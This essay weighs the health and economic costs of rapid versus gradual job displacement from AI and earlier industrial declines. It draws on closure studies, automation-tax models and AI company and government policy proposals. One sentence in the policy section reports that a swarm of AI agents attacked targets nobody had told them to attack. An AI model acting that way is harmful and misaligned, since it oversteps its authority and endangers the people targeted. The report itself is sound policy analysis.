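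A comparison of 514 Russian towns between 1991 and 1999 found that each 1% fall in industrial employment was associated with about 0.5 more deaths a year per 100,000 people. At that rate, the 39% fall in the median town would imply about 20 extra deaths per 100,000, whereas Russia's overall death rate rose by roughly 400 per 100,000 between 1991 and 1994. Comparing towns does not capture effects common to all of them, but lost industrial jobs evidently account for only a small part of the Russian crisis.

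The two countries make an interesting comparison, because the one that lost its jobs faster had far fewer extra deaths.

| | Hungary | Russia |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in industrial jobs | 53% from 1987 to 1995 (manufacturing) | 46% from 1987 to 1999 |
| Fall in men's life expectancy | 1.5 years from 1988 to 1994 | 7 years from 1988 to 1995 |
| Unemployment benefits | 70% of previous pay for six months, with payments for up to 24 months | Averaged 12% of average pay in 1993 |
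| Deaths recorded as due to mental disorders, per 100,000 | 14.6 in 1989, 25.6 in 1995 | 2.6 in 1989, 16.7 in 1995 |

Scheiring and colleagues think Hungary's benefits and early retirement schemes offset much of the harm. Their data give this some support, since Hungarian towns where more people drew unemployment benefits had slightly lower male death rates. But Russia also had much heavier drinking, a weaker state and far larger pay cuts, and two countries are too few to separate these causes. The comparison is still evidence against any simple rule that faster job loss means more deaths. Deaths recorded as due to mental disorders rose by a similar amount in both countries, although changes in how doctors recorded them may explain part of the rise.

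### Coal in Britain and Germany

Britain and Germany are better matched, since both were rich democracies shrinking their coal industries. In Britain, mines closed exceptionally fast after the miners' year-long strike ended in defeat in 1985. The number of miners fell from 250,000 in 1975 to under 50,000 by 1995, according to FREE Policy Briefs' *The Cost of Climate Change Policy* (2022).

Rud, Simmons and colleagues (2022) found in *Job Displacement Costs of Phasing Out Coal* that one year after the miners lost their jobs, their wages were 40% lower and their total earnings 80–90% lower. If both figures apply to the same men, they were working only about a sixth to a third as much as before. The first-year loss was far larger than among the displaced men in the Pennsylvania and Danish studies. The miners' earnings were still significantly lower fifteen years later.

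Rud and colleagues measured pay, not health. The closest evidence on health is a 1996 study of the coalfields by Christina Beatty and Stephen Fothergill, who found that many of the men left the labor force and that the number classed as permanently sick rose sharply. That rise is hard to interpret as a measure of harm. Some of these men had been ill for years, often from mining, but had kept working. Others were fit enough to work but claimed sickness benefits because there were no jobs.

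Germany closed its hard coal mines over several decades. In 2007 the government, the mining company and the union agreed to end production in 2018 without compulsory layoffs. Underground miners could generally stop work at around 50 and receive payments until their pensions began, and many younger miners retrained or moved to pits that were still open. These measures kept displacement low, but researchers have not compared the mental health of German and British miners, so the health benefit is an inference.

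Early retirement may also carry risks. After Austria's steel crisis, the government let older workers in some regions draw unemployment benefits for up to four years, which many used as a bridge to retirement. Andreas Kuhn, Stefan Staubli and colleagues found that men who left work earlier because of this policy were more likely to die early. This seems to conflict with the finding that long-term unemployed Germans became happier when they retired. Perhaps retiring helps people who are already out of work but harms those who would otherwise have kept working.

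Germany's remaining coal industry provides the clearest estimate of how the speed of a decline affects workers, because the plans compared have the same end point and differ only in speed. German law ends coal power by 2038 at the latest, and politicians have debated moving this to 2030. IZA's *Coal phase out in 2030* reports 9,960 coal-mining jobs in 2020. Haywood, Janser and Koch (2021) combined a forecast of when these workers would retire with a model of how people search for jobs, and estimated the lifetime cost to the workers under each date. An exit in 2030 would cost them a third more than one in 2038.

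The same model suggests that waiting until 2038 would avoid a quarter of the losses from a 2030 exit, whereas wage insurance would remove 80–99% of them. *The Welfare Costs of Job Loss and Decarbonization* (Haywood, Janser and Koch, 2024), a later version, finds that unemployment is only a small part of these workers' losses, which helps explain why topping up their pay in a new job would be so effective. But the model covers pay and job security and leaves out depression and early death. It also concerns about 10,000 people in a country with plenty of other jobs, and wage insurance only helps people who can find one.

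### America's telephone operators

In the early twentieth century, telephone operator was one of the most common jobs for young American women. Between 1920 and 1940, AT&T, which ran most of the telephone network, replaced operators with mechanical switching in more than half of it. Each city changed over at a particular moment, but the year varied from city to city. James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross used this variation in *Answering the Call of Automation* (2024) to compare cities that had changed over with cities that had not yet.

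Most operator jobs in a city disappeared after the change. This did not reduce employment among women who reached working age later, because clerical work and service jobs such as waitressing grew enough to absorb them. But ten years later, the women who had been operators at the time of the change were more likely to be out of work or in lower-paying occupations than similar women elsewhere.

These results cover only jobs and pay because census records don't include mental health. They also cannot show whether a slower change would have done less harm, because every city switched abruptly. But they show that a labor market can adjust well for new entrants while people already in the occupation end up worse off. In the United States, by contrast, losses from AI have so far fallen mainly on new entrants, possibly because employers have cut hiring first, and they might still cut staff.

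### Three ways speed could matter

A fast decline could have three effects: crowding, less attrition, and a shock to a whole community. The evidence is easier to assess for each one separately.

Crowding happens when many people need the same vacancies or services at once. Suppose a region has 200 suitable vacancies a month for 2,400 displaced office workers. If they all lose their jobs in January, the last to find work waits a year and the average wait is about six months. If 200 lose their jobs each month, each can find work within about a month.

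In *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss* (2011), Steven Davis and Till von Wachter followed American men who lost their jobs in mass layoffs after at least three years at a larger employer. Men laid off when national unemployment was below 6% lost the equivalent of 1.4 years of their previous earnings over the next two decades. Those laid off when it was above 8% lost 2.8 years of earnings.

The Pennsylvania study allows a rough estimate of how these losses could affect mortality. Davis and von Wachter discounted future earnings at 5% a year, so the losses amount to about 11% of each year's pay for twenty years when jobs are plentiful and 22% when they are scarce. In Pennsylvania, men who earned 10% less had a death hazard about 5% higher. Sullivan and von Wachter decline to claim that lower pay caused that difference. If it did, displacement would raise the death hazard by about 6% when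 jobs are plentiful and 11% when they are scarce.

The Danish closure study found a larger gap between areas of high and low unemployment in the first four years, but the gap had almost closed after twenty. The evidence that crowding does harm is therefore good for earnings and moderate for early deaths. There is very little evidence on whether it worsens distress, or on what happens when therapists, benefit offices and retraining courses are overwhelmed. These studies also measure job scarcity from any cause, so fast automation would do this kind of harm only if it eliminated enough jobs in one place or occupation to make work scarce.

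The best-supported benefit of a slower decline is that more jobs can be cut through attrition, so fewer people are displaced, and closure studies show that displacement harms health. Haywood and colleagues' estimate for German coal depends largely on this effect, because more miners would reach retirement by 2038 than by 2030. Reduced hiring and prolonged fear among staff offset some of the benefit, which ends once a technology eliminates jobs faster than people leave them voluntarily.

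The idea that a sudden loss harms a whole community, beyond the people who lose their jobs, has the weakest support. The rise in opioid deaths after car plant closures fits this idea, but no one has compared those counties with similar ones that lost the same jobs gradually. Stuckler and colleagues found that mass privatization had no clear link with deaths where more than 45% of people belonged to a social organization such as a church or union. That would also fit the idea if their main result were reliable.

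Slow declines can also be very damaging. West Central Scotland lost 62% of its industrial jobs over about three decades, and David Walsh, Martin Taulbut and Phil Hanlon found that death rates there fell more slowly than in most other former industrial regions of Europe. A gradual decline may give a town time to adapt, or it may drive away young people and employers until little is left to recover. Researchers could help settle this by using Danish or Finnish registers to compare towns that lost a given share of jobs over two years with towns that lost the same share over ten. They could count antidepressant prescriptions and hospital admissions for everyone who lived there at the start.

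## Economic models of how fast to automate, with health costs added

Until someone makes that comparison between towns, the best substitute is an economic model, which can hold the end point of automation fixed and vary only the time taken to reach it. Several economists have built such models and found that firms left to themselves would automate too fast. The models count lost pay and output, and none includes mental health or early death, but the most recent one is simple enough that they can be added by hand.

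### Why firms may automate too fast

A firm deciding whether to replace staff with software compares the wages it would save with the cost of the software. It has little reason to consider what happens to the staff afterwards, so it may automate too soon even if automating the work is good for society in the long run.

In *Inefficient Automation*, Beraja and Zorzi (2024) attribute overly fast automation to displaced workers' limited ability to borrow. Suppose a worker earns $50,000, loses the job, lives on $25,000 a year for three years while retraining, and then earns $45,000. If banks would lend against the future salary, the worker could spread the loss over a whole career. Banks mostly won't, so the worker has to cut spending in half. Under the model's assumptions about how people value money, an extra dollar during retraining is worth 1.8 times as much to the worker as one afterward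 (45,000 ÷ 25,000). The firm discounts at the market interest rate, about 2% a year, so it values the two dollars almost equally. Postponing automation would give workers more income when they need it most, at a modest cost to the firm, but the firm has no reason to do it.

A government that gave displaced workers enough money to get through the years of low income would have no need to slow automation. Beraja and Zorzi assume that governments can't do this fully, and calculate the best tax on investment in automation under that limit. They fit their model to the automation of routine jobs in the United States since 1980. The best tax starts at about 5%, rises to about 7% over a decade and falls to roughly zero by year 25. With the tax, automation takes 22 years instead of 16 to get halfway to its final level.

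Workers in the automated occupations gain the equivalent of 0.80% more spending for life, other workers lose 0.19%, and later generations lose 0.08%, for a small overall gain of 0.20%. The abstract of the working paper, Beraja and Zorzi (2022), *Inefficient Automation*, gave the gain as 4%. Beraja and Zorzi (2023) cut it to 0.20% in a later draft, and the published article kept the lower figure.

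Two details make the result more relevant to AI than it looks from the 0.20% figure. First, the gains were larger in experiments where wages in the automated occupations fell behind faster than they did after 1980. Second, the government would have to give the average automated worker about $19,000 to achieve the same benefit with payments, or $1.1 trillion for the 1980 workforce. By comparison, Congress budgeted $551 million in 2022 for the program that helps workers displaced by trade.

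Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, examine what happens when laid-off workers buy less. A firm that automates keeps all the savings on wages but shares the lost sales with its competitors. In their example, replacing a worker who earns $1 saves 70 cents and costs the industry 35 cents in sales. With ten equal firms, the firm that automates loses only 3.5 cents of that. Each firm therefore automates almost twice as much as the firms would choose together, and even their owners end up poorer. This argument concerns how much firms automate, whereas Beraja and Zorzi's concerns when. It also assumes that owners spend little of their extra profit in the same industry. Of the remedies the paper compares, only a tax on automation itself eliminates the excess automation.

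### Temporary taxes and the Colombian case

In *Optimal Gradualism*, Lehr and Restrepo (2024) work out how a government should phase in a shock that will make most people better off. In their model, workers in disrupted jobs move to other jobs slowly, at an estimated 2.7% a year for American routine workers. A temporary tax on the new technology props up wages in the disrupted jobs while people leave them. For routine jobs, the best tax starts at 7% to 16%, depending on how easily workers can borrow and share risks, and then fades. Without a tax, automation reduced the disrupted workers' lifetime welfare by 1–3%. With the tax, their welfare stays the same or rises by up to 1%, and everyone else's 8% gain shrinks by 1 to 2 percentage points.

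When workers can save, the best policy delays all automation for four or five years. The delay serves as advance notice, giving people time to build up savings or move.

In 1990 Colombia's government planned to remove very high import barriers gradually, then sped up, partly because it feared opponents would stop a slow reform halfway. Average effective tariffs fell by 45 percentage points in two years. Lehr and Restrepo estimate that workers in the newly exposed industries, 3.4% of the workforce, lost 10–12% of their welfare, while everyone else gained 2.4%. In their model, the best path would have cut tariffs sharply at once but kept about a quarter of the extra protection until 2000. Colombia's speed would have been right only if workers could leave the exposed industries at a rate of 20% a year, and the estimated rate is 3%.

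A slower reform would have spared the exposed workers a loss of 1 to 2 percentage points and left everyone else 0.1 to 0.2 points worse off. The exposed workers would have gained about ten times what everyone else would have lost per person, but they are outnumbered by almost thirty to one. The case for going slowly therefore depends on giving more weight to people who have fallen behind, which is reasonable but is a value judgment.

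Lehr and Restrepo also find that slowing the technology itself is a bad substitute for a tax. If automation technology had improved half as fast, welfare would have been 0.42% lower, even with no tax in place. A small tax deters only the automation that was barely worth doing, and the government can hand back the revenue. Slower progress makes all automation more expensive, including the most valuable, without raising any revenue.

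Their model leaves out the possibility, which they consider important, that retraining many people at once may be harder than retraining the same number over time.

### Levy Yeyati's model, step by step

Levy Yeyati (2026), in *Too fast to adjust*, builds a model around that missing piece. It has four parts.

**Adoption.** AI will eventually take over 35% of the work in the economy, and firms have already automated a tenth of that. The rest follows an S-shaped curve, slow at first, fastest in the middle and slow again at the end. With *a* as the share of the eventual automation that firms have completed:

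yearly increase in *a* = speed × *a* × (1 − *a*)

At a speed of 0.3, going from 10% to 90% takes 14.6 years. At a speed of 1 it takes 4.4.

Each automated job displaces one worker, so 31.5% of the workforce (nine-tenths of 35%) will lose their jobs at either speed. Displacement peaks at 2.6% of the workforce a year in the slow transition and 8.75% in the fast one.

**Retraining.** A displaced worker who faces no queue needs about nine and a half months to retrain and find work, a figure Levy Yeyati takes from federal training records. But the economy can retrain only so many people a year:

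workers retrained per year = capacity × (1 − e^(−1.26 × queue ÷ capacity))

If capacity is 2.6% of the workforce a year and 1% of the workforce is in the queue, almost everyone gets through at close to the normal pace, and the average wait is about a year. With 10% in the queue, the system runs at full capacity and the wait is nearly four years.

**Exit.** People in the queue occasionally get a chance to leave the labor force, for example through disability benefits or early retirement, and they take it if it looks better than waiting. Waiting looks worse when the queue is long or when many retrained workers arrive at once and lower the pay on offer. Levy Yeyati sets the model so that 8% of displaced workers leave for good in the slow transition, which matches a 2024 US survey of displaced workers. In that survey, the rate rose from 4% among those under 35 to 18% among those 55 and over.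 He bases the strength of the response on evidence that ten extra weeks of unemployment benefits slightly reduced the number of people who stopped looking for work.

In the fast transition, 26% of displaced workers leave the labor force. Since 31.5% of the workforce is displaced at either speed, exits amount to 8.2% of the workforce in the fast transition, compared with about 2.5% in the slow one. The extra 5.7% are people who would have found other work if the same jobs had disappeared more slowly.

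But the fast transition also delivers the productivity gain about six years sooner on average. The break-even gain is the size at which this benefit offsets the losses from extra exits and longer waiting. It is 12.0% if only output counts, with 8.1 points from exits and 3.8 from waiting. But people who leave work also gain free time. Levy Yeyati values that time at 58% of the lost earnings, based on an experiment that offered job applicants different combinations of pay and hours. This lowers the break-even gain to 7.2%, his main result.

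For comparison, he uses three outside estimates of how much AI might raise productivity. One is 1.4%, based on the working hours people report saving. The other two, 4.1% and 9.4%, are low and high cases from the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries. Only the 9.4% estimate is high enough to justify the fast transition. These estimates are rough and the OECD's date from 2024, so the gain could be much larger. But AI that raised productivity more would probably also replace more work, which would raise the break-even gain.

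The model also gives a reason why firms would choose the wrong speed. When a firm displaces one more worker at the peak of the slow transition, the total loss is worth about 2.5 years of average earnings. A little under half falls on that worker, and the remaining 1.29 years falls on everyone else in the queue, who wait longer. Five years after the peak, the loss to others from one more displacement is 0.46 years. Even a firm that paid its own workers in full for their losses would have no reason to wait for the queue to shorten.

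### How much depends on retraining capacity

Nobody has measured how many displaced workers an economy can retrain, so Levy Yeyati tries a range.

| Retraining capacity (share of workforce per year) | Break-even gain, 14.6 to 4.4 years | Same, counting output only | Break-even gain, 4.4 to 2.2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.25% | 3.4% | 5.5% | 8.9% |
| 2.63% | 7.2% | 12.0% | 11.0% |
| 1.31% | 9.0% | 15.5% | 10.0% |
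| 0.66% | 8.1% | 14.5% | 8.5% |
| 0.44% | 7.6% | 13.6% | 7.8% |

Doubling retraining capacity halves the break-even gain, so investing in retraining is a real alternative to automating slowly. The break-even gain also falls at the bottom of the table, where capacity is very scarce, but only because so many people give up even in the slow transition that a faster one adds fewer exits.

The main result assumes that displaced workers equal to 2.63% of the workforce can find new jobs each year, which may be optimistic. In a US workforce of about 170 million, that is about 4.5 million people. The main federal program trained 37,119 displaced workers in its 2024 program year. That number isn't directly comparable, because most people find new work without the program, but the government clearly controls only a small part of this capacity to move people into new jobs.

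The break-even gain also depends heavily on how much work AI eventually replaces and on the value of free time. It is 3.8% if AI replaces 25% of work and 9.9% if AI replaces 45%. Valuing free time at 30% of lost earnings raises it to 9.5%, while 72% lowers it to 6.1%. Changing the shape of the retraining formula, the strength of workers' responses or the number of jobs elsewhere moves it by less than a percentage point. If capacity grows by 5% a year, the break-even gain is 6.5%.

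Levy Yeyati's numbers apply only if AI replaces workers on a large scale, which may not happen. Chequer, Herkenhoff and colleagues, in *Labor, Despite AI*, estimate a model in which AI and workers strongly complement each other. Even when AI becomes far cheaper and more widely usable all at once, long-run unemployment in the model stays below 6.5%, because workers retrain and remain useful. Choi and Connell (2026), in *AI Deceleration (or Acceleration) by Taxation*, conclude that any fixed policy is fragile while nobody knows whether AI will mostly replace workers or help them.

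### Adding a health cost for every displaced worker

Suppose displacement does each worker health damage worth one year of average earnings, about $74,000 in Levy Yeyati's data, on top of the lost pay. Both transitions displace 31.5% of the workforce, so the total health damage is the same. But the model discounts future costs at 4% a year, so harm that comes six years sooner counts for more.

Averaged over the whole workforce, the discounted harm is 0.285 years of earnings in the fast transition and 0.228 in the slow one, a difference of 0.057. Each percentage point of productivity gain is worth about 0.075 years of earnings more in the fast transition, because it comes sooner. Dividing 0.057 by 0.075 gives 0.76, so the break-even gain rises by about 0.8 points, from 7.2% to 8.0%. There is a shortcut that gives the same answer for any two speeds:

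points added = 100 × harm in years of earnings × 0.315 × 0.60 × 0.04

The 0.315 is the share of the workforce displaced, 0.60 is the share of output that goes to workers, and 0.04 is the discount rate.

The damage might instead fall only on the extra people who leave the labor force. Levy Yeyati's 8.1 points for exits correspond to roughly 13.4 years of earnings per exit, so one more year of earnings per exit adds about 8.1 ÷ 13.4 = 0.6 points. This is nearly as large as the result for all displaced workers, a much larger group, because the slow transition would have spared these people altogether.

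Sullivan and von Wachter estimated that Pennsylvania men displaced at 40 lost 1.0 to 1.5 years of life. The Danish closure study implies a smaller average loss of about 0.3 years, based on its finding of about 11 extra deaths per 1,000 displaced men over twenty years and assuming that each man who died would otherwise have lived another 25 years.

The value of a year of life is harder to settle, so the table uses one, two and, in the last column, six times average annual earnings. Two years of earnings is near the top of the $100,000 to $150,000 range that American reviewers of drug prices often use. The six-year figure is included because the amounts that federal regulators assign to preventing a death imply several times the reviewers' figure. Each entry is the number of percentage points to add to the 7.2% break-even gain.

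| Life lost per displaced worker | Life-year worth $74,000 | Worth $148,000 | Worth $443,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 years (Denmark) | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.4 |
| 1.0 year (Pennsylvania, low) | 0.8 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| 1.5 years (Pennsylvania, high) | 1.1 | 2.3 | 6.8 |

If the same losses fell only on the extra exits, each number would be about a fifth lower.

Most of these additions are small next to the 7.2% already needed to offset lost work and waiting, and they matter only in a narrow range of cases. With the OECD's low estimate, the fast transition fails even without health costs. With its high estimate of 9.4%, the transition passes by about 2 points, so only the health costs in the right-hand column and the bottom row can reverse the result. If retraining capacity were twice as large, the transition would pass by only 0.7 points under the low estimate, and modest health costs would be enough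 to make it fail.

### Harm that grows when many people are displaced at once

The table assumes that displacement does the same damage at any speed. If a fast transition makes each displacement more harmful, every extra year of earnings' worth of damage per displaced worker adds 3.8 points to the cost instead of 0.8.

As a rough guide, displacement in the Danish study caused 34 more deaths per 10,000 men over four years where unemployment was high than where it was low. If the fast transition had the same effect, and each man who died lost 25 years of life, the loss would average 0.085 years per displaced worker. At $148,000 a life-year, this adds about 0.6 points. That estimate is probably too high, because the gap in deaths had almost closed after twenty years, which suggests that many of these men died only a few years early.

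Long waits also mean more distress among people who survive. In Paul and Moser's pooled studies, 34% of unemployed people had psychological problems, compared with 16% of people in work. If being out of work causes the whole difference, and such a problem reduces the value of a year by 30%, a person loses about 0.05 years of good health for each year in the queue. The model's 3.8 points for waiting are based on valuing each year in the queue at a little under a year of average earnings, so at $148,000 per life-year the distress adds roughly 0.4 points.

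With the Danish death figures and a value of $148,000 per life-year, the three costs come to about 1.5 percentage points, which would raise the break-even gain from 7.2% to 8.7%. This estimate is a guess built on several other guesses. Health costs probably make a fast transition noticeably harder to justify, but they probably matter less than how many people leave work or how much retraining there is.

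### Testing the assumptions

**Discounting lives.** The 0.8 points come entirely from counting later harm for less. They shrink to 0.4 with a 2% discount rate for health and to zero with no discounting, since the same people suffer the same harm about six years earlier. Many people find it odd to say that a death in 2036 matters less than one in 2030, and they would set this term to zero. Discounting also has an opposite effect, because it reduces the harm counted from each layoff. Much of the lost life in the Pennsylvania estimate would come decades after the layoff, and at 4% a year, a year lost 30 years from now counts as 0.3. Applying discounting consistently shrinks the Pennsylvania rows to about the size of the Danish one.

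The harm from extra exits, by contrast, remains at any discount rate because it falls on people whom only the fast transition harms. Without discounting, it rises slightly, to about 0.8.

Some people may benefit from leaving the workforce. The German and Austrian studies of retirement point in opposite directions, so the health effect of an extra exit probably depends on whether the person had a real chance of another job. If exits caused no loss, Levy Yeyati's break-even gain would fall from 7.2% to 3.8%, which reflects only the cost of waiting.

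An earlier paper, *Too Old to Adjust* (Levy Yeyati, 2026), finds that older workers give up more often and retrain less, so rapid automation does more harm when the displaced workers are older. By that logic, AI could spread faster if it mainly displaced people in their twenties. But in Finland the death hazard rose most among the youngest displaced workers, which the model cannot account for.

The model assumes every automated job displaces a worker, ignoring people who leave voluntarily. Suppose 4% of the workers still in automatable jobs leave each year, and employers don't replace them once AI can do the work. Then the slow transition displaces about 21% of the workforce and the fast one about 28%. Health damage worth one year of earnings per displaced worker would add about 1.5 points instead of 0.8, and about 1 point would remain even without discounting.

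This change strengthens the health case for going slowly more than any other. The economic part of the break-even gain would change too, and estimating that would mean rerunning the whole model. The sum also leaves out the people who would have filled those jobs.

The additions are proportional to the harm, so if displacement causes only half of the extra deaths, every number in the table halves. The evidence for causation is strongest for the early deaths after plant closures. In Denmark, there were about 36 extra deaths per 10,000 men in the first four years. Counting only those deaths, the loss is 0.09 years of life per worker, which adds 0.4 points even at $443,000 per life-year. The larger numbers depend on the long-run rise in deaths, which Sullivan and von Wachter link to lower pay but decline to call causal.

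**Health gains from faster AI.** AI might speed up medical research, catch diagnoses that doctors miss or take over dangerous work, and a slow transition would delay those benefits. They enter the calculation in the same way as the productivity gain. If full adoption brought health benefits worth 1% of average earnings per worker each year, the break-even gain would fall by 0.6 points.

To cancel the whole 1.5 points, AI would have to give the average worker about four and a half extra days of life for each year of full use. In the United States, that roughly equals postponing 210,000 of the 3.1 million annual deaths by ten years. This would be an enormous achievement for medicine, but it isn't absurd for a technology that already does well on hard diagnostic cases. People outside the workforce would benefit too.

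AI's medical benefits are a reason to avoid a slow transition only if they depend on replacing workers quickly. A hospital can use AI to read scans while an insurer takes ten years to shrink its claims department. A tax or rule that targets labor replacement could preserve most of the medical gains, whereas slowing AI research in general would postpone them. For people who value future lives as much as present ones, delaying a fixed number of displacements by six years has no benefit, while delaying a cure by six years means losing everyone it would have saved in that time.

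## Choices for AI companies and governments

Several groups share control over how fast automation happens, whereas in the economic models a single planner chooses the pace. Developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI decide what their AI models can do, when to release them and what to charge. Employers decide whether to replace workers with AI. Governments decide how much support displaced workers get, and could regulate both developers and employers.

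### How much responsibility developers bear

One argument for holding developers responsible is that they can foresee the harm. Suppose a developer's software leads its customers to displace 100,000 people. If those people fared like the men in Browning and Heinesen's Danish study, about 360 more of them than usual would die within four years. The developer could roughly estimate that number in advance, though not who would die. The estimate would be less certain for women because the closure studies measure their deaths poorly.

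A company that can predict a harm does not always have a duty to prevent it. An insurer that buys AI to process claims can lay off claims staff, shrink by attrition, or handle more claims with the same people, and the AI's developer does not make that choice. How much a layoff hurts also depends partly on public support, which the developer does not control either. Almost every labor-saving invention has displaced someone. If the makers of tractors and spreadsheets had been liable for every lost job, many inventions that made people richer might never have reached the market.

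Still, a customer's choice doesn't always excuse the supplier. In 2022, three American drug distributors agreed to pay up to $21 billion to settle claims that they had ignored suspiciously large opioid orders from pharmacies, though they admitted no wrongdoing. The comparison with AI is loose, because the distributors had a legal duty to report such orders, and replacing workers with AI is legal and often useful. But it suggests that a supplier that can see a pattern across many customers may have responsibilities that no single customer has.

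Levy Yeyati's model gives a reason to apply this to AI. At the peak of the model's slow transition, more than half of the loss from displacing one more worker falls on other job seekers. However well an insurer treats the fifty people it lays off, it cannot see how many others are already looking for work. A developer that sells to thousands of employers can see part of the total in its usage data, and a government can see more.

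One party's bad conduct also does not reduce another's responsibility. If an employer lays people off without notice, the developer's obligations stay the same. It is therefore more useful to ask what each party controls than to assign percentages of responsibility. Developers know what their models will soon be able to do, set the terms on which they sell them, and have money and political influence. It seems fair to expect them to use all of these to reduce the harm, but not to make them liable for every layoff. Governments bear most of the responsibility for supporting displaced workers, because no one else can do it on the necessary scale.

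### What AI companies have proposed

In its *Economic Policy Framework*, released in June, Anthropic (2026) ties its proposals to the US unemployment rate. At about 5%, it recommends investment accounts for all Americans, wage insurance, and tax credits for firms that keep and redeploy staff. At about 10%, it adds longer unemployment benefits, plus monthly payments for people who have used up their benefits or cannot find a first job, including graduates, whom unemployment insurance usually misses. If unemployment passes its historical peaks, the company suggests considering a basic income and new taxes, though it does not yet advocate specific ones.

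At the 10% level, if disruption happens faster than the economy can adapt, Anthropic would also support government rules and incentives to "manage the pace of displacement" at individual firms. It wants them to apply to every firm, because a firm that slowed down alone would lose its market to the others. Anthropic does not explain what the rules would require. The proposal concerns how fast firms displace workers, which a government could limit without limiting AI research, although Windfall Trust's *Brief #14*, a newsletter on the economics of AI, describes it as conditional support for slowing AI development.

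In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei argues that policy can give society more time by slowing job loss and supporting people financially. He would readily accept some inefficiency to keep people employed, since he expects AI's productivity gains to offset it. But he would not let the government block a model because of job loss, only because of cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control of AI systems, or automated AI research that speeds up those dangers.

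There are good reasons not to make job loss grounds for blocking a model. Blocking a model would keep it from hospitals as well as from employers planning layoffs, and a regulator would struggle to decide how many threatened jobs should be enough. But the harm is large enough to count. Anthropic's confidential draft bill, which leaked in October, would allow blocking only where a model threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion*. At the Danish rate, displacing about 14,000 people would cause 50 extra deaths within four years. Anthropic has since promised to rewrite part of the draft in response to safety advocates, whose objections were not about jobs.

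Anthropic has also committed $350 million of its own money, according to its summary page *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which shares its title with Amodei's essay. Of this, $200 million will fund research on economic policies and $150 million will fund a fellowship for people early in their careers. None of it replaces lost wages, and a million displaced workers sharing the whole sum would get $350 each. Windfall Trust argues that the framework leaves the government to pay for the damage. It suggests that Anthropic would better show its intentions by giving the public shares when it lists on the stock market, but Anthropic has not promised to do so.

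Amodei thinks that helping people find meaning without work matters more than replacing their income, but that policy cannot do it directly. *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice*, by Google DeepMind researchers, is more hopeful about policy, though it does not represent the company's views. Chan and colleagues recommend a mix of volunteering, civic roles and public jobs to replace what work provides besides pay. The experiment in the Rohingya camps supports their recommendation, since a simple part-time job improved people's mental health more than the same amount of money without work.

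Chan and colleagues first recommend protecting people's choices. They cite a study in which mothers who stayed at home but wanted to work fared worse than mothers who worked out of financial need but would have preferred to be at home. An employer could apply this by asking for volunteers before it lays anyone off, but finding enough volunteers takes time, so the pace of AI deployment matters here too. Chan and colleagues also warn against leaving people dependent on the state for a living. After oil prices fell in the 2010s, Gulf governments cut subsidies and often responded to protests by restricting civic freedoms. People living on payments from a few AI companies could have just as little bargaining power.

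In April, OpenAI published *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*, a 13-page plan that includes taxes related to automated labor, incentives for firms to retain and retrain staff, a public wealth fund and a four-day week with no pay cut (Fortune, 2026). It also includes safety nets that expand automatically, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the plan a starting point (The Next Web, *OpenAI calls for robot taxes, a public wealth fund*, 2026).

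A four-day week would spread the remaining work across more people, so more of them would keep the status and routine of a job. But paying five days' wages for four days raises the cost of a day's work by 25%. Employers lose nothing if AI makes each person at least 25% more productive per day, but otherwise they have a stronger reason to replace people.

In a September essay, Amodei called on AI companies to increase their models' capabilities more slowly. According to Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, his reasons were that AI systems had begun to help build their successors and that a swarm of AI agents had attacked targets nobody had told them to attack. Altman said OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis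 endorsed the essay without making similar commitments.

Slowing AI progress would not necessarily slow job displacement, since employers are not yet making full use of existing models. Displacement can even speed up while capability progress slows. Windfall Trust describes a proposal from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which the United States and China would verifiably limit computing power and algorithmic progress while deploying AI widely outside the riskiest fields. The group projects 50% economic growth in 2032 under that plan, and growth that fast would probably displace many people.

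### What governments could do

No federal law limits how quickly American employers can replace staff with AI. The table lists the main options and their status in December 2026.

| Option | What it does | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Advance notice of layoffs | Gives workers 60 days to prepare | Federal law since 1988, for larger employers |
| Disclosure of AI's role in layoffs | Shows where AI displaces people | Rules in New York and Connecticut, with California's due in July 2027; also in a federal draft from June |
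| Retention tax credits | Pay firms to move staff into new roles | Proposed by Anthropic; OpenAI suggests similar incentives |
| Taxes on automation or AI use | Make replacing people less profitable | Proposed, with no federal law |
| Workforce transition fund | Helps displaced workers | Part of Senator Mark Warner's July package |
| Limits on capability growth | Slow the development of new models | In the SAFE AI Act discussion draft |

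Advance notice is the only one of these that already applies nationwide, and it is weak. The required sixty days is far shorter than the four or five years in Lehr and Restrepo's model, and in 2003 the Government Accountability Office found that employers had given notice in only about a third of the layoffs the law seemed to cover. The Great American AI Act is the federal draft that would require disclosure of AI-related mass layoffs, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reported that industry, civil society and labor groups all opposed parts of the bill.

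Retention credits can waste money on firms that would have kept their staff anyway. Suppose a firm gets $10,000 for each of 100 workers it redeploys, but would have redeployed 75 of them without the credit. The government then pays $1 million to save 25 jobs, or $40,000 each. Anthropic acknowledges that credits can prop up unproductive firms and attract fraud, and that tying income more closely to jobs could backfire if AI permanently reduces the need for workers. A cheaper first step would be to remove a bias in the tax code. Revana Sharfuddin of the Mercatus Center, cited in Anthropic's *Preparing for AI's economic impact* (2025), notes that firms can deduct the cost of AI systems immediately but face many restrictions on deducting the cost of training staff.

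Taxes on automation have the best support from economic models. Beraja and Zorzi, Lehr and Restrepo, and Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas all recommend some version of one. In the first two models, the tax is highest in the early years and then fades as workers adjust. Anthropic's framework, by contrast, mentions levies on AI use only as a possible source of revenue once unemployment has passed its historical peaks, when much of the displacement would already have happened. The company's 2025 list of ideas for further study had placed token taxes, which charge for the text that AI systems produce, in a less extreme scenario.

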